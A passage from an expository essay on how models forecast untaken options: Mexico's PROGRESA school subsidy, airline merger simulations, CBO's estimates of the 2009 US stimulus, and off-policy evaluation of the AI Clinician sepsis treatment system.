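| Predicted result | No subsidy | Actual schedule | Higher payments, grades 6–9 only |
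|---|---|---|---|
| Years of school completed, girls | 6.29 | 6.83 | 6.97 |
| Years of school completed, boys | 6.42 | 6.96 | 7.07 |
| Girls finishing ninth grade (%) | 19.8 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Boys finishing ninth grade (%) | 22.8 | 28.0 | 31.8 |
| Cost per family (pesos) | 0 | 26,096 | 25,193 |

The alternative costs slightly less and adds between a fifth and a quarter to the gain in schooling, but it needs the higher payments to do so. When Todd and Wolpin removed the early payments without adding the higher ones, they lost about 30 per cent of the gain. The early payments went to children who would have attended anyway, but money for a younger child helps parents manage without an older child's wages. The loss was zero in families with one child and about 35 per cent in families with five or more.

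The trial couldn't test this schedule because the government offered every eligible family the same payments, and Mexican law did not allow it to vary them. The recommendation therefore depends on predicting how teenagers would respond to payments 43 per cent higher than any in the trial, and on long-run predictions, where the model is weakest. When Todd and Wolpin used it to predict a family's choices from the wedding onwards, predicted attendance at ages 12 to 15 was 6 to 10 percentage points too low. The new schedule is meant to help more children finish ninth grade. The model predicts that 20 to 23 per cent would do so without a subsidy, but about 31 per cent of 16- to 20-year-olds in eligible families had done so in 1997. The new schedule would also give nothing to families whose children leave school before sixth grade, who are likely to be among the poorest.

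### An objection to relying on wages

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, question whether the effect of a grant can be predicted from the effect of wages. A family receives the grant only if the child attends school and the wage only if the child doesn't. Parents may value an extra peso differently when a child is at school, perhaps because they have to buy shoes and notebooks, so raising the grant by a peso may not have the same effect as cutting the wage by a peso. *Education Choices in Mexico* also argues that structural models should draw as much as possible on differences that are unrelated to families' preferences, such as those created by a lottery between villages. Wage differences may not meet this condition, because villages near a city could have both better-paid work and parents who are keener on education. Todd and Wolpin's full model assumes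 that distance from a city affects wages but not parents' preferences.

Families A and B both have 860 pesos if the child attends school and 1,210 if the child works, so the comparison between them holds even if a peso is worth more in one situation than in the other. But it doesn't account for the possibility that parents in high-wage villages have different preferences, or that receiving a government grant changes how parents feel about school.

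Attanasio and colleagues therefore fitted their model to both the subsidised and the control villages and let the grant and wages have separate effects, so that they could test whether the two were equal. Their model is simpler in other respects. It leaves out decisions about having children and treats each child's schooling separately, so they couldn't use it to estimate how payments for one child affect an older sibling. They report that the model reproduces the trial's results well, but they had used those results to fit it and had no other group left to test it on. Todd and Wolpin add in their survey that the model is mathematically equivalent to one in which the grant has no direct effect on parents' satisfaction, so the subsidised villages weren't strictly necessary for estimating it.

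Despite these differences, both teams recommend moving money from primary to secondary pupils, and they predict similar effects from doubling the subsidy. Their agreement gives some support to the alternative schedule, although both models rely on the same survey.

Attanasio and colleagues also found that children's wages rose in the subsidised villages as children left work for school. Higher wages make work more attractive, so a nationwide programme could achieve less than a forecast based on fixed wages suggests. Todd and Wolpin simulated a 25 per cent rise in child wages under the original subsidy. The predicted gain in schooling fell to 85 per cent of its original size for girls and 69 per cent for boys.

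### Simulating an airline merger

Economists use similar models, with firms as the decision-makers, to predict whether a merger will raise prices. A merger simulation starts by estimating demand, meaning how many passengers an airline loses when it raises its fare and how many of them switch to each rival. The analyst then assumes that each airline sets the fare that maximises its own profit given the other airlines' fares, and infers the costs that would make the observed fares the most profitable choice. Finally, the analyst puts two airlines under one owner and solves the model again. Higher fares become more profitable after the merger because some of the passengers one airline loses when it raises its fare move to the other, and the owner keeps their business.

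Suppose two airlines fly the same route, each charging $200 and carrying 200 passengers a day, and each has this demand:

passengers = 400 − 2 × own fare + 1 × rival's fare

A fare of $200 maximises an airline's profit only if each passenger costs it $100, so the analyst infers that cost. After a merger, the most profitable fare is $250. But suppose demand is really:

passengers = 500 − 2 × own fare + 0.5 × rival's fare

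This version also gives 200 passengers at $200 and implies the same cost of $100. It differs only in that fewer of the passengers an airline loses switch to its rival. With this change, the merger raises fares only to about $217. Both versions fit the pre-merger figures perfectly, but one predicts a rise three times as large as the other. To choose between them, the analyst needs data on how passengers responded when the airlines' fares moved separately.

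Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulated fares with the fares that airlines charged after five American mergers of the 1980s. The standard method did not generally forecast the actual fares accurately. He then added information from after the mergers to find what the simulations had missed. Most of the unexplained change came from the airlines rather than from passengers. He concluded that an important reason was that the airlines did not compete as the model assumed.

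An earlier working paper under the same title, Peters (2003), covered six mergers and reported results more favorable to the method, which could account for a large part of the change in fares. Changes in costs or in the airlines' conduct explained most of the rest, while new competitors and shifts in demand usually mattered little. The simulated fares depended heavily on which of two demand models was used, as in the example above.

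An analyst who observes only fares will find it hard to tell a change in costs from a change in how airlines compete. If the merged airline in the first version of the example charged $270 instead of $250, the analyst could match that fare by raising the model's cost per passenger from $100 to $140. On a route with other airlines, the same fare could mean that they had all begun to compete less aggressively. Peters also reached his explanation after seeing the fares, so it would need to be tested on other mergers.

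The observed fares aren't a perfect benchmark either, because fuel prices and the economy also change while a merger takes effect. Some methods give a rise in fares after the later merger of Southwest and AirTran, and others give a fall. In Mexico, the lottery made the two groups of villages alike in other ways, so an inaccurate forecast would have pointed to the model or to sampling error. With airlines, the gap between forecast and observed fares may also come from an error in measuring the merger's effect.

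Later studies have tried to improve the simulations and repeat the comparison. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) fits a model to data from the second quarter of 2006 and simulates three mergers that airlines completed afterwards. The model lets rivals change the service they offer on a route, whereas the standard method changes only who owns the airlines. Linder's master's thesis, *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry* (2023), compares simulated with observed fares for three mergers since 2008. She says that research had left the accuracy of these forecasts largely unexamined, so much of the evidence has come from the five mergers Peters studied.

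### How far a passed test extends

Unlike many policy models, the Mexican model has been tested against outside results. Its record justifies some trust in predictions for landless rural families, for payments close to the original ones and for about a year ahead, and more trust for girls than for boys. Beyond that range, trust in its predictions has to rest on the model's assumptions.

Todd and Wolpin's survey includes a Canadian example in which the same type of model predicted accurately in one province but not in another. The Self-Sufficiency Project topped up the earnings of long-term welfare recipients for up three years if they found full-time work within 12 months. Lise, Seitz and Smith fitted a model of job search to the trial's control group in each of two provinces, British Columbia and New Brunswick, and predicted how the treatment groups would behave. In British Columbia the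 model matched the rate at which people left welfare for work very well. In New Brunswick it predicted that more people would leave than did. The programme was the same in both provinces, and the British Columbia results alone would have given no reason to expect the failure in New Brunswick.

Passing a test doesn't show that a model describes people's reasoning correctly, either. According to the survey, Leite, Narayan and Skoufias also predicted PROGRESA's effects reliably, using a much simpler model in which families don't plan ahead and decide about each child separately. We can't tell from the trial which model describes parents correctly, and for a small change to the subsidy it may not matter. But Todd and Wolpin also simulated replacing the monthly payments with a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade, and predicted that about ten percentage points more children would finish.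 That prediction depends on parents keeping a child in school for years with the bonus in mind. Most parents who thought only about the current year would ignore the bonus until the child was about to graduate.

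## The 2009 US stimulus: a policy graded by the model that forecast it

In February 2009, during a deep recession, the US Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a package of tax cuts, benefits, aid to states and public works with an estimated cost of $787 billion. The untaken option was to pass no such law. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares economic estimates for Congress, forecast the law's effects and later reported on them. Economists could compare their forecasts for the Mexican school subsidy with a randomised trial, but CBO had no control group for the stimulus, so it estimated the law's effects afterwards in much the same way as it had forecast them.

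### Multiplying each category of spending

CBO (2009) divided the law into categories and gave each a multiplier, the total amount that one dollar of the policy adds to output over several quarters. The multiplier combines direct and indirect effects. If a state receives a dollar of aid, spends 50 cents on salaries and saves the rest, the direct effect is 50 cents. Indirect effects follow when the state's employees spend their pay, or when public projects take workers away from private firms. CBO's staff used their judgement to choose a low and a high multiplier for each category, so that the range would cover most economists' views.

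| Category | Cost, 2009–2019 ($ billion) | Multiplier in March 2009 | Multiplier in February 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchases | 88 | 1.0–2.5 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Aid to states for infrastructure | 44 | 1.0–2.5 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Other aid to states | 215 | 0.7–1.9 | 0.7–1.8 |
| Benefits for individuals | 100 | 0.8–2.2 | 0.8–2.1 |
| Tax cuts for lower and middle incomes | 168 | 0.5–1.7 | 0.6–1.5 |
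| Tax cut for higher incomes | 70 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Business taxes, mainly affecting cash flow | 21 | 0–0.4 | 0–0.4 |

For federal purchases, the low estimate is 88 × 1.0 = $88 billion of extra output and the high estimate is 88 × 2.5 = $220 billion, spread over several years. The effect in any one quarter depends on when the government spends the money. CBO's report on the last quarter of 2009, *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (Lasky, 2010), divides the high multiplier of $2.50 into about $1.45 in the quarter of the purchase, 60 cents in the next quarter and 45 cents after that.

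Suppose CBO expected departments to buy $10 billion of goods and services in the third quarter of 2009 and another $10 billion in the fourth. On the high multiplier, the effect in the fourth quarter is:

10 × 1.45 + 10 × 0.60 = $20.5 billion

Output was about $3.5 trillion that quarter, so these purchases would have raised it by about 0.6 per cent. CBO added up the effects of every category and used the past relationship between output and unemployment to convert the extra output into jobs. It also allowed for people who start looking for work when jobs become easier to find.

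### The same calculation a year later

Lasky's estimates for the end of 2009 were very close to the original forecast.

| Effect of the law, last quarter of 2009 | Forecast in March 2009 | Estimate in February 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.4–3.8% higher | 1.5–3.5% higher |
| Unemployment rate | 0.5–1.3 points lower | 0.5–1.1 points lower |
| People employed | 0.9–2.3 million more | 1.0–2.1 million more |

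The match says little about whether the forecast was right. Lasky used almost the same multipliers and replaced planned spending with actual spending. In the last quarter of 2009 the government spent somewhat more than CBO had expected and cut taxes by almost $6 billion less, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. In the example above, if departments had bought $12 billion in the fourth quarter instead of $10 billion, the estimate would have risen to 12 × 1.45 + 10 × 0.60 = $23.4 billion. In simplified form:

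forecast effect = multiplier × planned spending

reported effect = multiplier × actual spending

If the true multiplier had been zero, both results would have been entirely wrong but would still have agreed, just as an AI judge may approve advice because it shares the adviser's mistake. A worse labour market would not have revealed the error either, because the report's implied estimate of employment without the law is actual employment minus the reported effect. If another five million people had lost their jobs, that estimate would also have fallen by five million, and the reported effect would have stayed the same.

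Riedl (2010), in *Stimulus Jobs Count*, made this objection for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the stimulus. He took 1.5 million as the midpoint of CBO's estimate of the jobs saved. If the economy had lost 30 million jobs, he wrote, the model's estimate of the loss without the stimulus would have been 31.5 million.

He is right about the arithmetic but goes too far in saying that the model ignores the real economy. CBO chose multipliers for an economy with high unemployment and interest rates near zero. Lasky estimates that in more normal conditions, higher interest rates would cancel about two-thirds of a stimulus's effect on output over two years. CBO also based the multipliers on evidence, including studies of how households spent their tax rebates in 2001 and 2008. But that evidence came from earlier policies, and the report applied it to the 2009 law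 without testing whether it held there.

The range of estimates also excluded failure. In the table of multipliers, every category except business taxes has a low multiplier above zero, so the law's estimated effect was bound to be positive even on the most pessimistic assumptions. Kling, an economist critical of how Congress uses CBO's models, complains that policy discussions leave out scenarios in which an intervention fails.

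### What CBO's director said

CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, accepted the central point at a March 2010 talk to business economists. When a questioner asked whether CBO's later analysis would have failed to detect a stimulus that did not work as forecast, he replied, "That's right. That's right." Opponents of the stimulus publicised his answer, and Riedl quoted part of it. The American Spectator's *CBO Director on Stimulus Effects* gives a longer transcript, which a writer sceptical of CBO's estimates typed from a video.

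The transcript is unofficial and dates the speech to 5 March, whereas the slides for Elmendorf (2010), *Fiscal Policy Choices*, are dated 8 March. But its wording closely matches Riedl's quotation, and it includes remarks that help Elmendorf's case. He said CBO had been explicit that it was repeating its earlier exercise, with no independent check. He also said CBO tracked how the money was spent and would change its estimates if new research justified it. He expected the best evidence to come several years later from detailed studies, such as studies of households that had received tax rebates at different times.

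CBO did change its estimates. *Where Did All the Money Go?* (Marglin and Spiegler, 2013) reproduces its 2012 estimate that the law raised output at the end of 2009 by 0.7 to 3.4 per cent. The low end of that range had halved since 2010, while the high end had hardly changed. New spending data would have shifted both, so the change probably came from the multipliers. A disappointing policy could therefore eventually lead to a lower estimate, but only if researchers found evidence against the multipliers by some other method.

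### A wrong baseline or a wrong effect

CBO said it made so little use of the employment figures because nobody could observe the economy without the law. Lasky acknowledges that output and employment in 2009 were lower than CBO had projected, but attributes this to a weaker underlying economy, not a weaker stimulus. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* for 2014 still says that new data add only limited information about the law's impact.

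In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two economists on Barack Obama's incoming team, published a chart forecasting US unemployment with and without a recovery plan. The Senate Finance Committee (2010) later published a version that added the actual rate. For late summer 2010, they had forecast about 7.2 per cent with the plan and 9.0 per cent without it, a difference of 1.8 points. Actual unemployment was 9.6 per cent, higher than the forecast without the plan.

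The forecast contained separate estimates of unemployment without the plan (the baseline) and of how far the plan would reduce it (the effect). Only the baseline minus the effect can be compared with the data.

| | Unemployment without the plan (%) | Reduction due to the plan (points) | Unemployment with the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 9.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Only the baseline was wrong | 11.4 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
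| Both were wrong | 10.5 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| The plan had no effect | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Only the effect was wrong | 9.0 | −0.6 | 9.6 |

The last four rows fit the actual rate equally well. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute who supported the law, testified that it had kept unemployment from approaching 12 per cent, a view close to the "only the baseline" row. *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), a paper by opponents, treated a rate of 10 per cent as proof that the law had failed. But the actual rate was 0.6 points above the baseline, so the baseline was too low unless the plan raised unemployment.

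The timing also suggests that the baseline was wrong. Elmendorf said in the same exchange that CBO had lowered its economic forecast considerably between January and March 2009, when the government had barely started spending the money. That doesn't show how large the plan's effect was. The Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) had warned two weeks before the law passed that the forecast provided "no useful standard against which to measure results".

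The law also required many recipients of stimulus money to count the jobs it paid for, and they reported 595,263 full-time equivalents for the last quarter of 2009. This count didn't depend on multipliers, but it didn't estimate the law's effect, because it could include people who would have had jobs anyway and it left out jobs that depended on recipients' spending elsewhere. It also covered only about a fifth of the money, since it excluded tax cuts and benefits.

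### The critics' own counterfactuals

John Taylor, a Stanford economist, argued that the data showed the stimulus had failed. He pointed out that household income jumped when the tax cuts and payments began in 2009, but total consumption hardly increased (Taylor 2010). This is evidence of failure only if consumption would have stayed level without the stimulus. If it would have fallen by $50 billion as the recession worsened, level consumption means the stimulus added $50 billion.

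Taylor also argued, with John Cogan, that states had used their grants to borrow less or save more rather than to increase spending. Marglin and Spiegler reply that this assumes states could have kept up their spending without the grants. Excluding oil-rich Alaska and Texas, states' emergency reserves fell from $23 billion in fiscal 2008 to $3 billion in fiscal 2010, while states received about $120 billion in stimulus grants over fiscal 2009 and 2010. State budget officers generally told Marglin and Spiegler that their states would have had to make cuts without the stimulus, including some officers in governments that disliked it. Marglin and Spiegler use differences between states to estimate that states spent about two-thirds of the money.

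They conclude that the law added about 2 per cent to output between mid-2009 and mid-2011, in line with CBO's estimate. The agreement is only a partial check, because they took their multiplier of 1.5 from other research. They also assumed that poorer households spent all their tax cuts and benefits, and that richer households and businesses spent none of their tax cuts.

Fernholz, writing in *The American Prospect*, defended CBO by observing that conservatives rely on the same kind of model when they promote tax cuts. That shows critics are inconsistent, but it doesn't make the multipliers accurate. Every estimate of the stimulus's effect must assume something about what would have happened without it, but some assumptions can be tested against new evidence. Marglin and Spiegler's work on state budgets did this for one of Taylor's assumptions, but repeating CBO's calculation didn't test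 its multipliers.

### Comparing the states

Differences between states provide evidence on the multipliers. But simply comparing job losses in states that received more and less money is misleading, because the law gave extra help to states in trouble. The states that received the most aid might have lost the most jobs even if the aid worked.

Chodorow-Reich, Feiveson and colleagues (2012), in *Does State Fiscal Relief During Recessions Increase Employment?*, dealt with this by studying $88 billion that reached states through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The law increased the federal share of Medicaid's costs. If the federal government pays an extra six cents per dollar, a state that spends $2,000 per resident receives $120 per resident, and one that spends $1,000 receives $60. They used only the differences in aid predicted by states' Medicaid spending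 before the recession. The Hamilton Project (2012) explains that those differences were plausibly unrelated to the states' economic prospects.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours such aid, reports the result as 3.8 job-years (one job lasting one year) for each extra $100,000, or about $26,000 per job-year. This is equivalent to an output multiplier of about 2. CBO's range for this kind of aid was 0.7 to 1.8, so the study gives no reason to think CBO exaggerated the effect.

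Another comparison between states may give a different answer. Researchers could use differences in highway funding, for example, but a dollar for road building may create fewer jobs than a dollar that fills a gap in a state's budget. The estimate also depends on which jobs they count. Counting only government jobs would overstate the effect on total employment if some of the public employees whose jobs the aid saved would otherwise have moved to private firms.

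Cross-state estimates also can't simply be scaled up to the whole country. Multiplying 3.8 job-years per $100,000 by $88 billion gives 3.3 million job-years, but the Medicaid study measures how much better some states did than others. For example, if one state receives $100 million more than its neighbour, the study's estimate, if correct, means a difference of 3,800 job-years between the two.

| | State with more aid | Neighbouring state | Difference | Total |
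|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | +3,800 | 0 | 3,800 | +3,800 |
| Residents spend some of the money next door | +4,800 | +1,000 | 3,800 | +5,800 |
| Some jobs move from next door | +2,800 | −1,000 | 3,800 | +1,800 |

The comparison also misses any effect that is the same in every state, just as the Brexit comparison missed effects common to all British firms. Taxpayers everywhere share the federal debt, and if households spend less because they expect higher taxes, every state loses sales. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might raise interest rates in response to a stimulus, though it kept short-term rates close to zero in 2009. The $88 billion was only about a tenth of the law's eventual cost, and the result may not apply to other parts of the law, such as tax cuts and road building.

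An estimate for the whole country therefore still needs a model of how states affect one another and how households and the central bank respond. *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025) simulates the American economy as if Congress had passed no such packages and had relied on an additional automatic programme. Dynan and Elmendorf, who was by then at Harvard, call their estimates "suggestive rather than conclusive".

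## The AI Clinician: a treatment adviser scored from the records it learned from

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure in response to an infection. Besides antibiotics, intensive-care doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented a computer system that had learned doses from past patients' records. They reported that its choices were on average "reliably" better than doctors', although the system had never treated anyone.

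The untaken option is the dose the system would have given instead of the doctor's. CBO judged the American stimulus with the same multipliers it had used to forecast the effects, whereas the AI Clinician's designers had real outcomes to work with. But those outcomes came only from patients whose doctors had chosen the doses, and the system had learned from records of the same kind.

### How the system learned its doses

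The training data covered 17,083 sepsis patients from a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later study of how doctors respond to the system. A program divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar measurements. In each state, the system could choose among five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, for 25 combinations.

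For each state and combination, the records show how often patients moved to each of the other states, recovered or died. These frequencies form a model of how patients respond to treatment. Komorowski and colleagues gave survival to 90 days a value of +100 and death a value of −100, then searched for the rule with the highest expected value. The search starts with any rule, calculates the expected value of every state under it, switches to a better dose wherever the model predicts one, and repeats until the rule stops changing.

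The designers limited the system to doses that doctors gave fairly often, as they explain in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). The resulting rule would have put more patients on vasopressors, mostly at low doses, and given less fluid than the doctors did.

### Three ways to score advice that nobody followed

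Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how a different rule would have performed. Rawat (2026) sets out the three main estimators in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. For a single decision, they are simple enough to work out by hand.

The first approach, known as the direct method, uses a learned outcome model, q, which predicts a patient's outcome from the recorded state and the dose:

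estimate = average of q(state, recommended dose)

Reweighting, or importance sampling, uses the patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended dose. If doctors give that dose to a quarter of similar patients, each patient who received it counts four times, to stand in for the three who did not. Everyone else has a weight of zero:

estimate = average of (weight × outcome)

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's prediction and uses the reweighted patients to correct it:

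estimate = average of [q(state, recommended dose) + weight × (outcome − q(state, dose given))]

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and 90 per cent of them would survive on the recommended dose. Doctors give this dose a quarter of the time, but by chance only 20 of the 100 received it, and 18 of those survived. The outcome model wrongly predicts 80 per cent survival, or 16 survivors among the 20.

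| Method | Calculation | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Learned outcome model | 80% | 80% |
| Reweighting | 4 × 18 ÷ 100 | 72% |
| Reweighting, divided by total weight | (4 × 18) ÷ (4 × 20) | 90% |
| Doubly robust | 80% + 4 × (18 − 16) ÷ 100 | 88% |

Plain reweighting is correct on average over many samples but can be very wrong in any one. If 30 patients had received the dose and 27 had survived, it would have given a survival rate of 108 per cent. Dividing by the total weight prevents impossible rates like this but introduces some bias in small samples. Komorowski and colleagues used this weighted version to score the AI Clinician.

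The doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the outcome model or the doctors' probabilities are right. Rawat tests this on simulated records where the true answer, about 2.3, is known. The wrong outcome model assumes that everyone benefits equally from treatment, when some benefit more. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation.

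| Method (1,000 records, one decision) | Bias, model right | Typical error, model right | Bias, model wrong | Typical error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned outcome model | −0.001 | 0.056 | −0.072 | 0.093 |
| Reweighting | +0.017 | 0.099 | +0.017 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | +0.003 | 0.065 | +0.002 | 0.076 |

The direct method is the most accurate if the model is correct. A wrong model biases its estimate, and more records would not remove that bias. The doubly robust estimate hardly changes when the model is wrong.

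### What happens over a long course of treatment

Treating a sepsis patient takes many decisions, and the weights for successive decisions are multiplied together. Rawat's second simulation has 500 records, each with 16 decisions about home visits to a family. A family could score at most 16 points.

| Method | Outcome model | Probabilities of past decisions | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
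| Learned outcome model | Right | – | +0.001 | 0.21 |
| Learned outcome model | Wrong | – | +0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reweighting | – | Right | −0.06 | 1.14 |
| Reweighting | – | Wrong | +79.1 | 86.7 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | +0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | +1.71 | 7.86 |

The doubly robust estimate is again close to the truth on average when one of its two parts is right. But an evaluator has only one set of records, and with the wrong probabilities a single estimate is typically off by more than six points, a larger error than even the wrong outcome model gives. Hospitals don't record the probability that a doctor would choose each dose, so evaluators must estimate it, and small mistakes multiply over the stay.

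A smaller example in the same survey shows where the variation comes from. It has 12 engine records, each covering four periods. In each period, someone kept or replaced the engine with equal probability. Only one record matches the rule under evaluation in all four periods, so it has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the other 11 have a weight of zero. The matching record's result was 2.224, so the estimate is 16 × 2.224 ÷ 12 = 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05.

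The average sepsis patient in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 four-hour blocks. If doctors had agreed with the system half the time in each block, only one patient in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, would have matched it throughout, which is about one person in the whole training set. Doctors often agreed with it less than that. Where they agreed 5 per cent of the time, one matching decision has a weight of 20 and two in a row have a weight of 400. The reply to critics nevertheless reports that more than 5 per cent of doctors' decisions matched the system's in 513 of the 750 states, and presents this as evidence that the system does not recommend rare treatments.

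### Why withholding treatment from the sickest can score well

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained similar rules on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's designers, including Komorowski, were co-authors. The rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, which makes little clinical sense.

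Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The records therefore link aggressive treatment with poor results and contain almost no examples of the alternative. An algorithm can give a rarely tried option a higher value than a treatment with a known high death rate, because there is so little evidence against the rare option. The AI Clinician's limit on rare doses was meant to prevent this.

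Scoring can go wrong in the same direction even when the records contain many untreated patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half are more seriously ill in a way the doctor can see at the bedside and the database does not record. Treatment lowers the death rate from 10 to 4 per cent in the milder cases and from 60 to 40 per cent in the severe ones. Doctors treat 30 per cent of the milder cases and 70 per cent of the severe ones.

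| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 150 | 6 | 350 | 35 |
| Severe | 350 | 140 | 150 | 90 |
| All | 500 | 146 (29%) | 500 | 125 (25%) |

A rule that treats nobody appears to have a death rate of 25 per cent, lower than the doctors' overall rate of 27 per cent. In reality, 35 per cent of these patients would die under that rule, compared with 22 per cent if everyone were treated.

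All three estimators make this mistake. The outcome model estimates a 25 per cent death rate for untreated patients in this state. Reweighting counts each untreated patient twice and also gives 25 per cent. Because the two estimates agree, the doubly robust method has nothing to correct. Testing the rule on patients left out of training doesn't help, because their doctors also treated the sicker patients more often.

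Statisticians call the unrecorded severity a hidden confounder. Rawat describes methods for calculating how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. In the example, the odds of treatment are 7 to 3 for severe cases and 3 to 7 for mild ones, so they differ by a factor of about 5.4. Namkoong and co-authors applied such a method in settings that included sepsis care. When hidden information could affect only one decision, their comparisons of treatment rules held up even for a factor above five. When it could affect every decision, the method stopped being informative at a factor of about 1.5. The second result is more relevant to a system that recommends doses every four hours, because doctors can see information missing from the database at every decision.

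Better records would help. In a simulated group of sepsis patients, Bennett and Kallus treated diabetes as a hidden condition and used earlier and current clinical observations as indirect evidence of it. Their method ranked treatment rules correctly in 82 to 100 per cent of tests in which ordinary estimators failed. But the method requires observations that reflect the hidden condition closely enough, and nobody can confirm from a hospital's records alone that they do.

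### A model that predicted no deaths

Gottesman and colleagues also applied the estimators to a rule that they had trained themselves. In their scoring, survival is worth +100 and death −100, and the value shrinks by 5 per cent for each four-hour block before the outcome. With 21 per cent mortality and an average of 13 blocks, doctors score:

0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) = about 30

If nobody died, the score would be about 50. The learned outcome model scored the new rule at about 70, which would require no deaths and an average stay roughly half as long. One likely reason for the high score is that an optimised rule favours the doses whose results the model overestimates. Rules trained inside simulators carry the same risk.

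Plain reweighting did even worse, with estimates that varied by many times the possible range of −100 to +100. A weighted doubly robust estimate gave a believable score and put the learned rule ahead of the doctors, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that this estimate uses the outcome model and so shares its optimistic bias. When they used the weighted form of reweighting without the model, the uncertainty grew and the rule's possible lead disappeared.

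They also found the recommendations unstable. They sorted patients into 100 states, trained a rule, and repeated the process from four other random starting points for the sorting. The new rules agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 per cent. The same patients and algorithm can therefore produce very different advice, although these figures don't measure the stability of the AI Clinician, which used its own sorting into 750 states.

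### The exchange with Jeter and colleagues

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) built their own version of the AI Clinician and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They also questioned the quality of the data, the four-hour blocks, and the recommendation of vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

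Komorowski and colleagues reply that the comparison with the no-drug policy is invalid because reweighting discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients to score that policy on. They argue that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They add that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so the results can't show whether the original study is reproducible.

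The last point is fair, but the defence of the score is incomplete. By its own account, reweighting can rank a harmful policy above doctors because of which patients it keeps. The same selection can favour a rule that gives drugs, if doctors tend to follow that rule with patients who are less ill than their records suggest. The AI Clinician's greater use of vasopressors rules out only one version of this bias. Comparing how ill the matching and non-matching patients were would have been more persuasive, although the comparison could cover only what the hospital had recorded.

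In a second database of about 80,000 patients, the 2018 study also reported that mortality was lowest among those whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Hidden severity could also produce this pattern, since doctors may depart from usual doses because of something unusual about the patient. The measure of matching was also crude. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that it compared average doses over a stay, so a patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

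They are clearer about the system's purpose than many of their readers were, and call it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* had announced the study along with plans for hospital trials and a commercial product.

### Whether models can predict how patients respond

In answer to doubts about the model of patient responses, Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' own policy. The simulated mortality rate was 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average stay was 14.5 blocks, compared with 14.4. This close fit to the past provides little evidence about an untaken option, because frequencies counted from patients whom doctors treated should reproduce those patients' death rate when the simulated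 doctors behave in the same way. The simulation did not test what happens when the doses change.

Later research has not filled this gap. Rawat cites controlled evaluations from 2024 in which the results of learned treatment rules were sensitive to missing data, noise, how designers weighted outcomes, and assumptions about how drugs move through the body. He concludes that studies based only on past records are not evidence that following the recommendations would help patients. Models can reproduce average mortality under existing care, but nobody has shown that they predict individual responses to unfamiliar doses well enough to judge a new rule.

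The size of the claimed benefits is another reason for doubt. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that systems like the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from around 13 per cent to around 5. That would mean preventing about three in five deaths by changing the doses of treatments doctors already use. But Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that randomised trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality.

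The newer OVISS study used the same approach to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Its rule recommended starting vasopressin when the dose of the first drug, noradrenaline, reached about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors had waited until 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, warns that the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than expected. In randomised trials, patients given vasopressin-type drugs were 0.95 times as likely to die as other patients, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which is consistent with no benefit. The guide acknowledges that better timing might produce a larger effect than the trials found.

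### Still no trial of the AI Clinician's advice

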